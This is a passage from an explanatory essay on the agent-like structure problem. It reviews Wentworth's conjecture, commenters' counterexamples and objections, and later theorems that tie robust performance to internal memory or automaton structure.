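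Real systems often have only part of the structure, so the measure has to combine scores for different parts. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. Suppose the bad planner, which draws accurate maps but rarely reaches the exit, scores 1 for its model, 0.1 for its planning and 1 for its goal. The average is 0.7 and the product is 0.1. If struct is an average, a theorem that guaranteed a score of 0.7 would not guarantee that a system can plan. The measure also has to include how the parts are connected, because a program could score 1 on all three parts even if its map, planner and goal never exchanged information.

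A reader of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* asked whether the parts must be separate in space or whether it is enough that they operate at different times. The reader also asked why the goal couldn't be one more object in the world model, and what makes modelling and searching two different processes if a system uses the same heuristics to predict the world and to search.

The answers depend partly on the world model's interface, meaning which queries are allowed, and Wentworth leaves this open. The mapping program's grid can answer "is there a wall here?", but on an icy floor it can't by itself answer "where would I end up if I moved left?" If "what should I do now?" is an allowed query, the lookup table has a world model.

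### Easy claims and easy counterexamples

A weak enough definition makes half of the conjecture true almost automatically. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a system can control a distant part of the world only if it predicts and offsets everything else that affects that part, and that any internal process that allows this is a world model "by definition". Under this definition, whatever selects the right row of a successful lookup table is a world model, so saying that a competent system contains one adds no information. Richens and colleagues similarly object to the Good Regulator theorem because they don't consider a deterministic policy meaningful evidence of a model.

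If the model and the search have to be separate parts, counterexamples are easy to find. Commenters suggested a black hole, which pulls distant matter into a small range of states, and a nuclear bomb, which reliably changes everything for miles around. Another suggestion was an animal species that spreads to new places and alters them. Natural selection has adapted the species to do this, but it is hard to say where its world model or planning would be.

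The usual response is to strengthen the premise. The commenter who proposed the bomb conceded that it leaves things in disorder, which is not a small range of states. Another suggested requiring that a system's actions depend on the starting situation, and a bomb's do not. The commenter with the weak definition wanted to require that the system succeed against strong opposition, so a thermostat would qualify only if it could keep a room warm while a hostile civilization tried to cool it. Each change is reasonable, but together they bring the premise closer to a description of an agent, which could make the conjecture trivial again.

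Commenters also disagreed about what "very likely" means. One dismissed the example of a computer that automatically exploits a security flaw, because hardly any computers contain such a program unless a person with a world model has put it there. Someone replied that hardly any lumps of matter contain a person either. An exploit is much simpler than a person, so it is more likely to arise by chance. Without an agreed distribution over systems, neither side can show that the other is wrong.

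The conjecture doesn't claim the reverse, that a system with a world model and a search process will steer the world. A commenter pointed out that a general modelling and planning algorithm connected to real sensors and motors would be too slow to do anything interesting.

### Wentworth's conditions

Wentworth gave no credit for behavioural equivalence and also set conditions on the mathematical framework of a solution. The framework must allow for hidden states, since people and machines never see the whole state of the world. It must also describe brains and neural networks without becoming unmanageably large. A system with 1,000 binary memory cells has about $10^{301}$ possible states, so a theory that has to list them one by one is useless for it. Wentworth doesn't require the framework to handle quantum mechanics or anything else that hardly matters in everyday life.

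He would accept a proof in any framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof would have to rule out every such framework. His example to follow for a disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved it for one formal system of arithmetic, but the proof carries over to any other that is expressive enough.

Wentworth expected some people to try to disprove the conjecture with Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no general procedure can decide from a program's code whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. He answers that real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs, and that the theorem applies only if the conjecture is put in a rather specific form.

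He compares this with "proving" that learning is impossible. Consider a function that assigns yes or no to each of the 1,048,576 binary strings of 20 digits. If any such function is possible, seeing its values for a million strings reveals nothing about its values for the other 48,576. Learning works in practice because the functions people care about have more structure. Wentworth therefore wants a disproof to hold even in environments with realistic features, such as a limit on how fast information travels and laws that are the same everywhere.

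This is a good answer to Rice's theorem, and there are two more reasons to think the theorem doesn't refute the conjecture. First, the theorem is about what a program computes, whereas the conjecture is about how the program computes it. Second, the theorem limits what a procedure can decide, not what is true. For example, every program either halts or doesn't, although no procedure can tell which in every case.

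But the unequal standards make the conjecture very hard to refute. A reader asked whether one system that steers the world without a model or planning would be enough to refute it. The answer was that it could be in principle, but might only show that the description of the problem was missing something. Wentworth added robustness to the premise in this way, although he says he had intended it from the start. He also allows further conditions, and concedes that whether a condition is too restrictive is a subjective judgement.

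His standards make sense if the aim is to find a true theorem, because a failed version then only shows where to look next. They make less sense if people use the conjecture to assess the risks of an actual system, because it could be proved in one framework and still fail in other plausible ones. Altair is more even-handed, and says that proving a policy can perform robustly without any agent structure would be just as exciting as proving the conjecture.

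### The prize and the theorems since

Kwa offered a prize to anyone who solved the problem before Wentworth did, with proportional rewards for partial contributions. He planned to reduce the prize to zero over about a year. None of the later theorems defines struct, but each proves a small part of the conjecture.

The post *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* is the most direct attempt to derive something about an implementation from robust performance. It measures robustness by how fast a policy's successes increase as its environment grows. If a lookup table with a default action has rows for $C$ combinations of starting state and goal, then in the environment of size $k$

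$$\text{successes of the table} \le C + \text{successes of the default action}.$$

For example, suppose a program starts on any square of a grid and has to reach the centre, but can never move outwards. If the grid extends $k$ squares in each direction, "always move left" succeeds from $k$ squares, while a competent program succeeds from all $4k^2 + 4k$ squares around the centre. When $k = 100$, these counts are 100 and 40,400. A table that covers 1,000 starting squares succeeds from at most 1,100.

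The post assumes that policies are finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and read their input one symbol at a time. If a policy's successes grow faster than those of every default action, the policy must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. Some of these inputs have more symbols than the automaton has states, so it must revisit a state while reading them. The automaton therefore contains at least two loops, each leading to a different action.

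This conclusion is about the inside of a system, but it is weak. In the grid example, the rule "move towards the centre column, then towards the centre row" is enough, and it has no map and does no search. Every finite automaton that computes the policy must have the loops, so the loops can't distinguish between two automata with the same policy. The paper says that the loops are a long way from agent structure.

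Nayebi proved two results about memory in 2026. The first is that a policy must often fail if its memory is the same after two histories that call for opposite bets. Suppose an event has a 90% chance after one history and a 10% chance after the other. If the policy can't tell such histories apart in a fifth of its tests, its average failure rate is at least 8.9%. The second result, which he calls *informational modularity*, is that if the tests fall into several groups, a policy with a low enough failure rate must remember what matters for each group. The memory doesn't need to have separate parts, because a thoroughly scrambled record could contain the same information.

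*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that must do well in several domains without being told which one it is in. Suppose two mazes look identical at a junction, but the agent should turn left in one and right in the other, and the wrong turn reduces the value it gets by one unit. The agent always reaches the junction after ten steps, and each step reduces the value of later rewards by 1%. In each maze, the agent falls short of the best possible value by at most 0.1. The theorem implies that an observer who saw only the agent's memory at the junction could correctly identify the maze at least 89% of the time, if the two were equally likely.

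The paper's second theorem states that the local dynamics can be decoded from the memory, but it needs a much stronger assumption. The memory must be sufficient to predict the value of each action for a set of test goals. Since those values are predictions about the next state, the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

| Result | Performance it assumes | What follows | What is missing |
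|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | A limited failure rate on all goals up to some depth | The policy determines the transition probabilities | Hidden states, internal parts, search |
| Cifuentes | The same, with a stricter limit on failure | The same, even with random choices and hidden states | Internal parts, search |
| Harwood and colleagues | The best possible performance for one reward | The policy carries a fixed number of bits about the environment | Hidden states, internal parts, search |
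| *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* | Successes that grow faster than those of any default action | The automaton has at least two loops | Hidden states, a world model, search |
| Nayebi | A low average failure rate on bets about observations | The memory separates histories that call for opposite bets | Separate parts, search |
| *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* | Nearly the best possible value in every domain | The memory separates domains that require different actions | Separate parts, search, hidden states other than the domain |

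None of the results in the table proves the clause about search. But they are all stronger than "very likely", because they hold for every policy that meets their premise. They can be this general because their conclusions are weak enough for scrambled programs to satisfy, and lookup tables too when the set of tasks is finite.

Harwood and colleagues propose two extensions that would bring their result closer to Altair's sketch. One would cover policies within $\delta$ of the best performance, like those in his bound. The other would use algorithmic information theory, which measures information by Kolmogorov complexity instead of averaging over a distribution.

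Cifuentes gives a reason to expect the answer to depend on the class of policies. He compares agents with methods for testing whether a number is prime. A well-known randomized test relies on elementary facts about arithmetic, while the deterministic method requires deeper mathematics. Similarly, a policy that can choose at random may need to understand less about its environment than a deterministic policy that does equally well.

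### One definition or several

Altair hopes for a single natural definition, like Claude Shannon's measure of information, which people found convincing because Shannon derived it from a few intuitive axioms. If a natural standard of robust performance implied one particular structure, that would be a similar reason to call the structure an agent. Dovetail likewise says that a proof would be a fairly strong argument for the definition of "agent" it used.

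The contrary view is that the different purposes for which people ask about structure may each need their own definition. For example, someone who wants to give a system a new goal needs to know whether it contains a goal specification that can be replaced, while someone who wants to know what a robot has learned about a building only needs to recover the information, wherever it is. Nayebi's results lend this view some support. He concludes that "necessity is task-relative", since different tests require different internal structure.

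According to *Behavior versus structure*, structure matters because agent-like structure implies that agent-like behaviour will generalize, whereas good behaviour on some inputs doesn't imply this. Researchers could therefore judge a definition by how well it predicts a system's performance in new environments. The bad planner has recognizable parts but seldom reaches the exit, so a definition that gave it a high score would do badly by this standard. That definition might still suit an engineer who wanted to repair the program.

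Shannon's measure is still standard, but Xu and colleagues needed a different one for readers with limited computing power, so Shannon's example doesn't settle the matter in Altair's favour. However, if researchers use several definitions, their results may not combine. For example, a probe and an edit might show that a system has a map that affects its moves, and retargeting might show that it has a replaceable goal. These tests might still not show that the system uses the map to plan a route to the goal.
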